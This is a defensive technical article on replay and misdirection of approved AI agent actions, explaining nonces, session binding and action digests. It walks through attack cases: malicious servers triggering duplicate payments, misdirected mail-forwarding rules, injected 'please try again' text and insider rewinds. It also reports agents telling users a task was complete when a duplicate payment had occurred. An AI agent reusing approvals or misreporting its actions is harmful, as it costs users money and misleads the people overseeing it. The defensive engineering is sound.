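# Nonces, session checks and target validation against replayed or redirected AI agent actions

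## How an approved agent action can be repeated or misdirected

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by operating other software, such as by reading a mailbox, editing files or moving money between accounts. It acts by sending requests, some of which matter enough that a person, or a policy written by a person, must approve them first. Each approval covers one stated action. But an approved request can still do harm if a service runs it again, if someone uses it in another session (a bounded series of exchanges that a system treats as a unit), or if it takes effect on a different account from the one the approver had in mind.

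Engineers use three kinds of checks against repeated or misdirected actions. A nonce is a value that the receiver accepts only once, so it can tell a repeated message from a new one. Session checks tie a permission to the session in which the user granted it. Target validation compares the resource a request would affect with the one the user approved. The problem is older than agents. In network security, a replay means presenting a once-valid message again where it is no longer valid, and *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes the agent version as reusing a valid authorization that the system assumes will be used only once.

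### From proposal to result

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, developers give it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a form for the arguments, and the model responds by naming a tool and filling in the form. This tool call is only a proposal. A gateway, a program that checks each tool call before the tool runs it, compares the proposal with its rules and shows it to the user if the rules require that. The tool then carries out the call and returns a result, which the model reads before proposing another call or stopping.

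Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools that Anthropic released in November 2024. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that the user sees; it keeps the conversation, asks for consent and decides what to permit. The clients run inside the host, and each talks to exactly one server. The servers offer the tools. To call a tool, a client sends the tool's name and arguments, and the server sends back a result. Because the full conversation stays with the host, a bank's server cannot observe the user clicking "approve". It depends on evidence in the request, usually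 a token, which is a piece of data that shows a service that an approval or permission exists.

The protocol leaves most of this to developers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call and that applications show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on the protocol in May 2026, before the current version came out. That guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), notes that many implementations ask the user to click "allow", but some have no way to codify the approval that follows.

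### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing $500 to $5,000 in a message produces a completely different fingerprint, and a good hash function makes it impractical to construct a second message with the same fingerprint. But anyone can compute a hash, so a hash alone doesn't show who sent the message.

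A message authentication code adds that information. The sender computes it from the message and a secret key shared with the receiver, who repeats the computation and compares the results. If the two codes match, someone with the key produced the message and nobody has changed it since. A digital signature uses two keys instead. The sender signs with a private key, and the receiver verifies the signature with a public key that can be given to anyone, so a service can check signatures without being able to make them.

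In *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, each user message carries an authentication code computed over the user, the session, a hash of the message's content, a nonce and the time. Both sides first put these fields into a standard form, with sorted names and no spaces, because a stray space would change the code. In *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), each confined coding agent instead signs its tool requests with a private key. The agent's identifier comes from a hash of the matching public key, so no agent can claim another's identifier without that agent's private key.

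Both computations depend only on the message and the key, so the same bytes verify every time they arrive, no matter how much later. A valid signature shows which key holder signed the message and what the message contains, but not whether the service has already acted on it.

### One transfer, three failures

For example, an agent that handles a user's invoices might propose a $500 transfer to one supplier. The host shows the amount and the account, and the user approves. That approval authorizes a single payment.

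*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank can pay twice on one approval even when every token works only once. A $500 transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement never arrives, so the agent submits an equivalent request. The issuer has a record that the first token is spent, so it issues a second one, and another $500 leaves the account. The paper calls this semantic replay, which means using one approval more often than it allows, even with new tokens. An exact copy of the original request would also cause a second payment at a bank that didn't check for copies. Both failures happen because no one checks whether the approval has already been used up.

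An attacker can deliberately cause an approved action to repeat. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an invoice-payment workflow in LangGraph, an agent framework that saves its state at set points to recover from failures. The workflow's state was saved after the user approved the payment, and would not be saved again until the agent had both paid and fetched a receipt. The attacker controlled the server that supplied the receipt, but did not touch the payment service or the approval. If the workflow fails after the payment but before the next save, it returns to the saved state, in which the payment is approved but not yet made, and the agent pays again.

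*Another session uses the permission.* Suppose the user approves the transfer, then closes the session because the supplier has withdrawn the invoice. An hour later, an agent working for a colleague finds the unused token in a shared log and presents it to the bank. The amount and account are right, and the token has never been used, so a check for repeats finds nothing wrong. Nobody checked whether the request came from the session and sender the user had approved. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording which human stands behind an agent's action, ties each token to a session for this reason. A thief can then use a stolen token only inside the original session, although the default lifetime of 24 hours leaves plenty of time for that.

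*The money goes to another account.* The request is new and comes from the right session, but somebody may have altered the account number after the approval. Or the request may be unchanged but name a saved payee whose account details have since changed. Wu and colleagues produced the second kind of failure with Cline, a coding agent, and a mail service that applies each command to whichever mailbox is currently active. The agent set up an approved forwarding rule on a disposable test mailbox, then switched to the real mailbox for a read-only check, during which a malicious server caused an error. The user restored the agent's task history to the point just before it created the rule, and the agent issued the command again. Restoring the history had not switched the mail service back to the test mailbox, so the rule was applied to the real one and began forwarding real mail. Nobody compared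 the mailbox that the command would change with the one that the user had approved.

Xu and colleagues distinguish an action's identity from its context, which helps to separate these failures. The identity is the user, the operation, the complete arguments and the target resource. The context is the program that executes the action, the session, the task, and the versions of the policy and tool description in force. Paying a different account changes the action's identity, and moving to another session changes its context. Repeating a payment changes neither, so a gateway that examines one request at a time can't detect the repeat. It needs a record of earlier actions.

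### Why injection and forgery are separate problems

Much of the writing on agent security concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page, an email or a tool's output and the agent treats it as an instruction. Planted text might lead the agent to propose a $500 transfer to the attacker. If a careless user or a loose policy approves the transfer, it will pass all three checks, because the proposal is new, belongs to the current session and names the account that will receive the money. *HDP* acknowledges a similar limit in its protocol, which cannot by itself detect when injected text leads a legitimate agent to record a genuine step with a misleading summary.

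Replay and misdirection both start from genuine evidence of an approval. Forgery differs because no approval ever existed, so the attacker has to fabricate the evidence. Authentication codes and signatures defend against forgery.

Xu and colleagues tested this division on 282 workflows, each containing several kinds of attack. A control that judged only whether an action was permitted stopped every unauthorized first action but let through every altered argument and every duplicate. A control that tracked only how approvals were consumed stopped all the altered arguments and duplicates but let through every unauthorized first action. The split is this clean partly because the workflows were scripted to isolate these faults, but it does show that neither control can replace the other. In practice the problems also overlap. An attacker who plants the words "the transfer failed, please try again"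 uses injection to cause a replay, and in that case counting how often the approval has been used does help.

### Repetition without an attacker

Programmers usually decide when ordinary software repeats a request, but with an agent, the model often decides, based on the text in its context. It may retry an action after a timeout or make a new plan that includes a step it has already taken. It may also delegate part of the task to a second agent, which then requests the same action.

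*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) points out that after a timeout, retrying risks a duplicate and not retrying can leave the task undone. Models' choices can also shift with the order of the options. When the guarantees of a status lookup were vague, listing "retry" first lowered the retry rate of GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 by 17 to 27 percentage points, mainly on two of the four tasks.

Xu and colleagues ran three model families through 10,152 trials in which the outcome of a high-risk action was uncertain. In 39.8% of the trials, the agent proposed a call equivalent to the original. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a delegation or restart.

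Repeating a request does not always repeat its effect. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) counted actual duplicates, using simulated services that kept a ledger of every effect. Frontier models instructed to act exactly once duplicated only 0.5% of the actions whose acknowledgement went missing after a timeout, because they usually looked up what had happened before trying again. The 58% above measures something different, and Li's agents had both an explicit warning and, for most actions, a way to check. Duplicates were far more common when checking could not help. In 56% of cases where the original request was still on its way, the lookup found nothing, the agent sent the request again and both took effect. When the network delivered a single request twice, the duplicate rate was 74%. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes that contained a duplicate, so the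 user would probably learn of a second payment from the bank statement rather than from the agent.

MCP makes repeated calls routine. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client that loses its connection while waiting for a response must send the request again with a new request number. The server is supposed to treat the lost connection as a cancellation, but under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, it need only stop work "as soon as practical", and the $500 may already have gone by then. Calls are also repeated when a server asks the user for an answer, such as a confirmation, because the client sends the original call again with the answer attached and a new request number. So a gateway cannot recognize a duplicate by its request number, and it cannot simply refuse every call it has seen before.

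Parallel work and recovery can also lead an agent to repeat an action. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has approval to buy one laptop for a school and splits into two branches to compare suppliers. If the system merges the branches carelessly, it pays both suppliers. *ACRFence* (2026) tested a coding agent that went back to a saved state after completing an irreversible action. The agent duplicated the action in all ten trials with the restore and in none of the ten without it. Ten trials are few, and the save point was just before the irreversible step, where it would do the most harm, though that is also a natural place for a developer to put one.

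### Who can cause a failure

An eavesdropper can copy messages in transit or from a log and resend them later, but cannot alter a signed message or write a new one without the key. Encrypted connections keep most eavesdroppers out, but the NSA guidance warns that MCP itself can neither enforce nor verify encryption. It also warns that MCP relies on bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, but does not set rules for their renewal, revocation and reuse. Someone who steals a bearer token can make new requests as well as repeat old ones.

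An agent may call a malicious server or tool during its normal work. Wu and colleagues assume that the operator of that server or tool knows how the agent's recovery system behaves, and can use the server or tool to feed the agent misleading content and return an error at any time they choose. The operator cannot forge an approval or edit the saved state. The server or tool may also replay an old tool result to the agent, the attack that *TRAP* (2026) examines.

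Another user, or another agent on the same machine, may have their own valid credentials and try to use someone else's permission. *Names Are Not Objects* requires signatures even on a single computer because every process running under a user's account can connect to the program that grants requests. *ACRFence* also considers an insider, such as an employee with access to the rewind feature, who rewinds the agent to a point before it used a one-time approval and then redirects the agent.

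The last possible cause is a fault in the runtime, the software that runs the agent and passes its calls along. Without any attacker or stolen secret, the runtime can repeat an action by delivering a message twice, crashing at a bad moment or retrying too readily. When Li added a layer that silently retried failed calls, as many software libraries do by default, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

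All of this assumes that the checking component and its records can be trusted. Xu and colleagues tested that assumption. With correct tool descriptions, their system allowed no unsafe action in 9,584 cases. When they wrongly marked tools that change things as read-only, 97% of the cases ended in an unsafe action.

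## Nonces: checking that a request is new

A copy of a signed request passes the same signature check as the original, so a bank needs a separate test of freshness. A request is fresh if its sender made it for the current exchange and the receiver has not already accepted it. *Attacking authentication protocols* (1996) uses the term "freshness attack" for the replay of a message from an earlier run of a protocol.

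### Four ways to test freshness

The bank can issue a challenge by sending the agent an unpredictable number, which the agent includes in the request it signs. The Open University's *Network security* describes this as a way for a receiver to check that a message is not an old one. A request recorded last week cannot contain a number that the bank chose a second ago. The bank only has to store unanswered challenges, but every request requires an extra message, and both sides have to be online at the same time.

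The IETF's *Evidence Challenge* (2026), a draft from the body that develops internet standards, applies this method to agents and gateways. A service that has to decide on an agent's action sends a challenge, and each challenge allows one attempt to present evidence. The draft states explicitly that this does not reserve the action or guarantee that the service will carry it out only once, so a bank would need another check for that.

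The agent can also choose the random value itself. The bank then keeps a list of every value it has accepted and refuses any request whose value is already on the list. This avoids the extra message, but the bank can never delete an entry, because it would then accept a recording of the request that used that value.

With a timestamp, the agent writes the current time into the request, and the bank refuses requests that are too old. Their clocks must roughly agree. *Timestamps and authentication protocols* (Mitchell, 2005) gives the usual rule. If clocks differ by at most T and a message takes at most D to arrive, a receiver whose clock reads t accepts any timestamp between t − T − D and t + T. The receiver can refuse messages with timestamps outside this window without keeping a list. But a copy that arrives while its timestamp is still inside the window looks valid, so to catch it the receiver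 must store every message it has accepted within the window, or at least a hash of each.

A counter needs the least storage. The agent numbers its requests, and the bank keeps the last number from each sender and refuses anything that isn't higher. But if an agent makes several calls in parallel, request 8 may arrive before request 7, and the bank will then refuse request 7. IPsec, a protocol for encrypting network traffic, handles this with a sliding window, which lets the receiver also accept a lower number if it is recent and has not appeared before. The sender must also never lose count. If a developer restores an agent to a saved state and the counter goes back too, the bank will refuse the agent's next few requests as repeats.

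Real systems mix these methods, most often by adding a timestamp to the sender's random value so that the receiver can eventually delete old entries. Kerberos, a login protocol for computer networks, uses the timestamp both in place of the random value and to decide when to delete entries. *Kerberos V5* (Neuman, 2005) has the server store each client's name and the time of its request to the microsecond, and refuse any later request that matches. If a client's clock is coarse, two honest requests can have the same time, and the second will look like a replay. Clients should avoid this by increasing the microsecond field.

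### How a protocol with nonces accepted an old key

A nonce shows that some part of an exchange is new, and it is easy to assume that it covers the rest too. The best-known example of this mistake comes from Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, who explain "nonce" as meaning "used only once". Their protocol gives two computers, A and B, a secret key for one conversation. Each already shares a long-term key with a trusted server. There are five messages:

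1. A sends the server both computers' names and a nonce.
2. The server replies with the same nonce, B's name, a new conversation key and a packet for B, all encrypted with A's long-term key.
3. A forwards the packet to B. It contains the conversation key and A's name, encrypted with B's long-term key.
4. B sends A a nonce of its own, encrypted with the conversation key.
5. A subtracts one from B's nonce and sends back the result, encrypted with the same key.

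A is well protected because the server's reply must contain the number that A has just chosen. An intruder therefore cannot substitute an old reply and trick A into using an old key. B has no such assurance about the packet in message 3. Needham and Schroeder recognized that B could not tell whether the key was new without storing all of A's earlier keys indefinitely, so they added messages 4 and 5.

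Denning and Sacco showed in *Timestamps in key distribution protocols* (1981) that this was not enough once a conversation key had leaked. The Security Protocols Open Repository's *Needham Schroeder Symmetric Key* describes how an attacker can exploit a recording of an old conversation after getting hold of its key. The attacker sends B the recorded packet. B decrypts it, finds A's name and the old key, and replies with a new nonce encrypted with that key. The attacker decrypts the nonce, subtracts one and sends it back, and B accepts the attacker as A.

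The correct answer to B's new nonce proved that someone held the key at that moment, but it didn't prove anything about when the server had issued the key. "A key may have been used recently, yet be old", according to lecture slides from UT Austin.

Denning and Sacco fixed this by having the server put a timestamp inside B's packet, which also let them drop messages 4 and 5. The timestamp stopped the replay of an old key, but the new protocol had a smaller flaw. According to the Security Protocols Open Repository's *Denning-Sacco shared key*, Gavin Lowe found in 1997 that an attacker could send B the same packet twice, and B would accept the second copy as a request from A for another key. Lowe's version, in the repository's *Lowe modified Denning-Sacco shared key*, keeps the timestamp and restores the exchange of B's nonce.

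*Authentication Revisited* acknowledges that the attack would let an enemy impersonate A indefinitely, and repairs the original protocol with one more nonce instead of a timestamp. B chooses this nonce first, A passes it to the server, and the server seals it inside B's packet next to the new key. B can then recognize its own recent nonce.

The same mistake is easy to make with agents. Suppose a bank sends an agent a challenge, and the agent signs the challenge with its key and attaches the user's approval of the $500 transfer. The bank learns that the key's holder is present now, but the approval could be a month old if nothing ties it to the challenge or to a date.

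### aiAuthZ step by step

The authorization system *aiAuthZ* combines a sender's random value with a timestamp. Its gateway runs on a separate machine from the agent and holds a secret key for each user. When a user types "pay the supplier's $500 invoice", the message arrives with its authentication code over five fields (user, session, hash of the text, nonce and time), and the gateway works through these steps:

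1. It compares the timestamp with its own clock and refuses the message if the time lies outside a window, 300 seconds by default.
2. It recomputes the authentication code and compares the two. The comparison takes the same time wherever the codes first differ, so an attacker cannot guess a code piece by piece by timing the refusals.
3. It tells a shared store to record the nonce if the nonce is absent. The store looks and writes in one indivisible ("atomic") operation. If the nonce is already there, the gateway refuses the message.
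4. It checks whose session this is. The first verified message ties the session to its user, and the gateway refuses messages from anyone else in that session.
5. It makes this the session's active message for a limited time. Every tool call must carry the identifier of the active message.

The gateway should check the authentication code before the nonce. If it recorded nonces first, anyone who saw a message in transit could send a junk message with the same nonce before the real one arrived, and the gateway would then refuse the real message as a repeat. Junk messages could also fill the nonce store.

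The code must cover the nonce as well. Suppose it covered only the user, the session, the text and the time. An attacker could copy the payment message, replace its nonce with any other number and send it on. The code would still be correct, because nothing it covers has changed, and the store would have no record of the new number. The attacker could do this as often as they liked until the timestamp expired. If the code left out the timestamp too, the attacker could update that and carry on forever. When the code covers both, any change to either makes it wrong, and only someone with the key can compute a new one. (Whether a signature should also cover the tool and every argument is a separate matter. Here the user signs a sentence, and the agent works out the tool call later.)

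The nonce makes the user's message single-use, but one message can lead to many tool calls, all carrying the same message identifier. If the agent times out and calls the transfer tool again while the message is still active, the gateway finds a verified user, a permitted tool and a current identifier, so the nonce check doesn't block the second payment. A limit on how often the agent may use each tool might stop it, but only if the operator set the limit very low. A nonce also doesn't help when an agent gets a new token for an old approval.

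The published evaluation provides little evidence about replay. In its main experiment, 15 language models faced eight attack scenarios, and the share of attacks that reached a tool fell from as much as 75% to zero. But the gateway treated the caller as a non-owner throughout, so this tested the permission rules rather than the nonces. On a set of banking tasks, the gateway blocked seven attacker-directed calls, which the paper attributes to a list of known payees. The same list also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. The best evidence for the identity checks comes from nine reconstructed incidents. The full design blocked all nine, while rules based only on a call's arguments blocked four. In the other five, someone impersonated the owner rather than replaying a request.

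Only the software's own unit tests cover replay. All 58 tests pass, including some that cover nonces, which is decent evidence that the code refuses a repeated nonce on a developer's machine. The tests don't show what happens under heavy load or when a server restarts.

### How long to keep a nonce

A timestamp lets the gateway delete old nonces from its list, because it can refuse a message that is too old to pass the timestamp check without needing the nonce. At 200 requests a second, with each nonce kept for 300 seconds, the list holds 200 × 300 = 60,000 entries. At 100 bytes each, they take up 6 megabytes, so storage is rarely a problem.

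But 300 seconds is too short a time to keep a nonce if a sender's clock runs fast. Suppose the gateway accepts timestamps up to 300 seconds either side of its own clock, and the user's clock is 300 seconds ahead. The payment message arrives at 12:00, timestamped 12:05, and the gateway will accept that timestamp until 12:10. If it deletes the nonce 300 seconds after arrival, at 12:05, an attacker can replay the message for the next five minutes and cause a second payment.

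So the nonce may have to stay on the list for 600 seconds. Keeping it until 300 seconds after the message's timestamp works for every sender. The list still holds about 60,000 entries if clocks are accurate, and 120,000 in the worst case, when every sender's clock is 300 seconds fast. *aiAuthZ* lets its nonce records expire but does not specify when, so anyone who deploys it should check the expiry time.

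Someone may also set the gateway's own clock back, perhaps to correct an error. Timestamps that had expired then become acceptable again, but the gateway has already deleted their nonces. Mitchell proposes that each device keep a correction that it adds to its clock only for security checks. When the clock goes back ten minutes, the correction increases by ten minutes, so the time used for checking never decreases.

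Mitchell's devices also move their clocks forward when they get a message from a device that is ahead, so that they don't need a central clock. But one broken clock that jumps to the far future can push every other device's clock forward, until the whole network stops working. Mitchell suggests capping the size of each jump, or asking a trusted third party for the time when the difference is large.

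A list of used nonces cannot catch an attacker who controls the connection and holds a message back instead of copying it. If the user's clock is five minutes fast, the attacker can hold the payment message for nearly ten minutes, and it will still have a valid timestamp and a nonce the gateway has never received. By then the user may have given up and paid the supplier some other way. Mitchell calls this problem very difficult to deal with and credits Li Gong with first describing it. A challenge would limit the damage because the gateway can time it by its own clock.

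### Simultaneous copies, separate servers and restarts

An attacker might send two copies of the payment message a millisecond apart. If the gateway looks up the nonce and records it in separate steps, it may look up the nonce for the second copy before recording it for the first. It would then find no record of the nonce either time and accept both copies, an error programmers call a race condition.

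The atomic operation in *aiAuthZ* prevents it, because the store returns "absent" for the nonce to only one of the two requests. Chio, open-source software that checks agents' tool calls, prevents it with a lock that makes every other request wait while one looks up and writes its nonce.

This check fails if the two copies of a message are checked against different lists. A busy service runs several gateways side by side, and if each keeps its own list, a message that the first has accepted still looks new to the second. With ten such gateways, one message could cause ten payments. *aiAuthZ* lets the gateway keep nonces in its own memory to make development easier. An operator who runs several gateways without switching to the shared store gets no protection against replays between them, and no error message warns of this.

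Kerberos has the same problem with services that share an identity. Neuman requires these services to share one record of past requests, unless the application's design makes the record unnecessary. MIT's Kerberos documentation, *replay cache*, illustrates the danger of replay with the command "delete first message in mailbox", which deletes a different message each time it runs. According to the documentation, an attacker who stops a request from ever reaching the first service can still use it once at a second service on the same machine, because no record of it exists.

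A single list may be impractical for very large services. TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web traffic, lets a returning visitor's browser send data in its first message, before the server can issue a challenge. The current IETF standard covers three defences against replay of this early data, which are single-use tickets, a record of first messages, and freshness checks. Halfrost's *TLS 1.3 0-RTT and Anti-Replay* reviews the options for a company with servers in several zones. The best option is for one zone to hold the authoritative tickets and for every other zone to refuse early data that relies on them. A weaker design gives each zone its own list, which limits an attacker to one replay per zone. That might be fine for loading a web page, but a bank with five zones could end up paying the supplier five times.

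If the gateway keeps the list only in memory, a restart erases it, and every message from the last few minutes can pass again. An attacker who knows how to crash the gateway may be able to cause this deliberately. Under Neuman's rule for Kerberos, a server that has lost its record must reject all requests until the permitted clock difference has passed. Firefox's test code, on Searchfox, checks for similar behaviour in TLS, where a restarted server refuses early data until at least one full window has passed. If clocks may differ by 300 seconds either way, the safe wait is 600 seconds, because a message that arrived just before the crash could have a timestamp 300 seconds ahead and remain valid for 300 seconds after that.

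Ten minutes is a long time for a payment service to refuse requests, and agents will probably keep retrying throughout. The alternative is to write each nonce to disk, which MIT warns can slow down heavily loaded servers. MIT's software also has a setting that turns the record off and reports every request as new. MIT intends this setting partly for services with their own protection against replays, but also allows operators to choose it for speed.

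Even with a list on disk, it matters whether the gateway records the nonce before or after the payment. If it records the nonce after the bank has paid and crashes in between, a copy of the message will cause a second payment. If it records the nonce first and crashes before the payment, it will reject the user's retry as a replay and the supplier won't be paid. Recording first is safer for payments, but after a crash somebody has to check whether the payment went through.

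### A full list in Chio

A fixed-size list can also fill up. Chio's source code is public, so anyone can check what happens then.

When Chio allows a tool call, it can issue a signed nonce that lasts 30 seconds. The nonce is tied to a single agent, permission, tool server, tool and hash of the arguments. The tool server has to present it before running the call. Chio checks that the nonce hasn't expired, matches the call and has a valid signature, and then checks that it isn't on the list of used nonces. This feature is off by default.

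The default list holds 16,384 nonces. It is a "least recently used" cache, which makes room for a new entry by deleting the one that has gone unused for longest. Chio's lookups don't count as use, so the oldest nonce is always deleted first, and the code doesn't check whether it is still valid. Above about 546 calls a second (16,384 divided by 30), Chio can therefore delete a used nonce before its 30 seconds are over.

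At 1,000 calls a second, Chio discards its record of a used nonce after roughly 16 seconds. If the tool server used the nonce as soon as it was issued, a copy of the call would pass for nearly 14 seconds after that. The copy has to match the original call exactly, so it could pay the same supplier the same $500 again but couldn't send the money elsewhere.

An attacker can't push entries out of the list with invalid nonces, because only correctly signed ones reach it. But an agent with permission to do something harmless, such as reading a file, could quickly make 16,384 permitted calls and push out the record of a payment. The attack requires a fast agent and a stolen nonce, and most deployments will never get near 546 calls a second. The gap is still odd, because Chio's documentation requires each nonce to succeed exactly once. Chio denies the request if the list fails in other ways, but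 it raises no error when the list is full.

The operator can raise the limit to the highest expected rate multiplied by the lifetime, so 1,000 calls a second needs at least 30,000 entries. A stricter fix would refuse new calls whenever the list is full of nonces that haven't expired, although an attacker could then fill the list to block everyone else.

Chio's default list also has a problem with clocks. Chio times the list's entries with a clock that only moves forwards, but checks a nonce's expiry against the system's date and time. If someone sets the system clock back by a minute just after a payment, the list stops counting the nonce as used after 30 seconds, while the expiry check keeps accepting it for about another minute. The code allows other kinds of storage, with instructions for their developers to keep each record until the expiry time written in the nonce. To avoid this problem,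 they would have to judge that time by the same clock as the expiry check.

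## Binding an approval to one exact action

With *aiAuthZ*, the user signs a sentence, such as "pay the supplier's $500 invoice", and the agent works out the transfer afterwards. The nonce stops anyone from using that sentence twice, but it doesn't stop an attacker from altering the transfer the first time. If malicious code changes the amount to $5,000 or swaps the account number after the approval, the nonce is still unused and the bank still pays.

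So the approval has to cover the transfer itself. The usual method is an action digest, a hash of the tool call and all its arguments. The user's device signs the digest together with the nonce, and the gateway recomputes the digest just before the call.

### Computing the digest for the $500 transfer

As in *aiAuthZ*, the data first has to be put in a standard form, a step that programmers call canonicalization. Sorting the names and removing spaces isn't enough for a tool call, because the agent may also leave out fields for which the tool has defaults. *Faramesh* (2026), a system for controlling what agents execute, throws away the model's explanations, fills in the defaults, replaces free wording with terms from fixed lists and puts the fields in a set order. The transfer might come out like this:

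```
{"amount":"500.00","currency":"USD","from":"10023381","repeat":"never","to":"44170093","tool":"transfer"}
```

The rest takes five steps:

1. The gateway chooses a nonce and sends it to the user's phone with the standard form.
2. The phone displays the transfer, and the user approves it.
3. The phone hashes the standard form to get the digest, hashes the digest together with the nonce, and signs the result.
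4. Just before calling the bank, the gateway takes the arguments it is about to send, puts them in standard form and computes both hashes again.
5. It checks the signature against the new result, records the nonce as used and sends the transfer.

If someone changes the amount to $5,000 after step 3, the gateway gets a different hash in step 4 and the signature no longer matches.

A single signature has to cover both the nonce and the digest. If the phone signed them separately, an attacker who had collected approvals could combine the signed nonce from an unused approval for a $5 coffee with the signed digest of last month's $500 transfer. Both signatures would be genuine and the nonce would be new, so the combined approval would pass.

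### Leaving out a field

If the developer forgets to include the destination account in the standard form, the digest is the same whether the money goes to the supplier or to a thief, so the user has in effect approved paying $500 to anyone. If the developer omits the currency, an approval to pay 500 dollars also covers paying 500 pounds.

The "repeat" field is easier to overlook because the user never typed it. If the digest doesn't cover it, an attacker can add "monthly" and turn one payment into a standing order. The gateway should fill in defaults before hashing and refuse any field that the standard form doesn't include. The approval protocol in *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) has a formal completeness condition, which requires the digest to cover every field that can affect what the approval permits.

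*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes a 2025 flaw in a programming editor that recognized approved MCP configurations by name. After the user approved a configuration, an attacker could put a malicious command under the same name, and the editor would still trust it. Tying the approval to a digest of the configuration's contents would have let the editor detect the change, because a different command produces a different digest.

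Some fields don't exist yet when the user approves an action. A commit in Git, the version-control system, records a time and the commit before it, and neither is known in advance. Sambrook and Sovio's system therefore signs only the files and the commit message. Leaving out such a field is reasonable if an attacker can't do much with it. For a bank transfer, the bank's reference number is probably safe to leave out, but the exchange rate isn't.

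### Deciding when two requests are the same

Most tool calls use JSON, a text format in which the order of fields has no meaning. A standard form can easily handle this by sorting the fields. *tool_use Is Not invoke()* (Das, 2026) gives the example of two requests for 100 US dollars, one with the amount first and one with the currency first, which should produce the same digest. But sorting doesn't help a gateway match "$500" with "500.00 USD". The gateway needs a rule written for the transfer tool, which might convert every amount to cents and every currency to a three-letter code. This rule needs care because "$500" could also mean Canadian dollars.

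Rules can also treat different actions as the same. "Acme Supplies" and "Acme Supply" may be two companies, or one company with its name mistyped. If a rule ignores small spelling differences, an approval to pay one can be used to pay the other, so the digest should contain the account number instead of the name. Das warns against treating text and numbers as equivalent unless the tool's definition explicitly allows it. An account called "00417" becomes 417 when a program reads it as a number, and 417 might be someone else's account.

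Long numbers are also a problem because many programs store numbers in a format that is exact only up to about 16 digits. These programs silently round 9007199254740993 to 9007199254740992, so two accounts with those numbers would get the same digest, however good the hash function. Storing account numbers as text avoids this.

Treating two different actions as the same is usually the worse mistake, because an approval for one then works for the other. If the gateway instead fails to recognize that two forms of one action match, it refuses a legitimate transfer and the user has to approve it again. This second mistake also matters in a system that counts how often an approval has been used, because the system treats a reworded repeat as a new action.

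Xu and colleagues measured how often CapLease, their system for tracking the use of approvals, made each mistake. They tested it on 324 pairs of calls with the same effect and 324 pairs with different effects, covering 27 high-risk tools. They did not use these pairs to develop the system. Rules written for each tool cut the number of equivalent pairs that the system failed to match from 45 (13.9%) to three (0.9%). The system never treated the calls in a pair with different effects as the same action.

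This is a good result, but 324 pairs is only 12 per tool. Even if they were a random sample of real calls, a true error rate of nearly 1% could still produce no errors. An attacker would also search for a pair that the rules get wrong. CapLease refuses ambiguous calls instead of guessing, which is sensible when a wrong guess could pay the wrong account.

Tools that accept free text are much harder to handle. An agent with access to a command line can delete a file with a standard command or a one-line program, and nobody can list every way of doing it. *CAVA* (2026) argues that a decision tied to an action's raw text can miss different text with the same effect, so it works out what the action does and hashes that. This argument is stronger for prohibitions than for approvals. An agent can get around a ban on one exact command by rewording it, but a reworded version of an approved command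 fails the check. For a command line, binding the approval to the exact text is probably safer.

The gateway can also compare the calls without hashing them. The deployed version of *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, compares the structure of the approved call with that of the actual one. Its permits also identify the stored value behind each argument, so an account number from the user's address book doesn't match the same number from an email.

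### Whether the approved request is the one that ran

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, distinguish proving that a request was authorized from proving that it is the request that ran. In their design, the agent gives the gateway a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a request satisfies a policy without revealing private information such as the agent's spending limit. The proof covers a hash of the request and a nonce.

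Suppose the agent presents a valid proof for the $500 transfer and the gateway returns "permit", but the program that makes the call then sends $5,000. The proof is still valid, because the agent computed it before the call and it doesn't cover what the program did afterwards. A better proof of the same kind wouldn't help. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández conclude that something trustworthy has to be present during execution, such as protected hardware or a component that issues verifiable receipts. Their prototype has neither, and they describe this as an open problem.

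The gap gets much smaller if the program that checks the approval also makes the call. SUDP, the protocol from Yu and colleagues, works this way. The agent never holds the bank credential. A separate program, the custodian, stores it in encrypted form, and the agent writes its request with a placeholder where the credential would go. The custodian needs a grant, a signed approval of one operation, before it can act:

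1. A component outside the agent's control puts the request in standard form, as an operation *o*. This includes the action, its target, an expiry time and the number of permitted uses, which would be one for a payment.
2. The custodian issues a random value *r*, valid for a few minutes.
3. The user reads the operation on a trusted device and approves it with a passkey, a private key that never leaves the device's secure storage. The passkey signs β = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)), where H is a hash function, ‖ means joining pieces of data together, and the label is a fixed text that marks the purpose of the signature.
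4. The custodian deletes *r*, checks the expiry time, computes β again from the operation it received, and verifies the signature.
5. It unlocks the credential and makes the call itself, using only what the operation contains.

The custodian deletes *r* even if a later check fails, so the user may have to tap again if a grant is damaged, but the damaged grant can't lead to a payment. During the same approval, the passkey also produces the key that unlocks the stored credential. Someone who steals the custodian's files therefore can't use the credential without the user's passkey.

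All this adds 0.76 milliseconds to a call, but Yu and colleagues simulated the passkey in software and didn't count the time a person takes to read the request. They prove the protocol's security by hand from standard assumptions and leave automated checking to future work.

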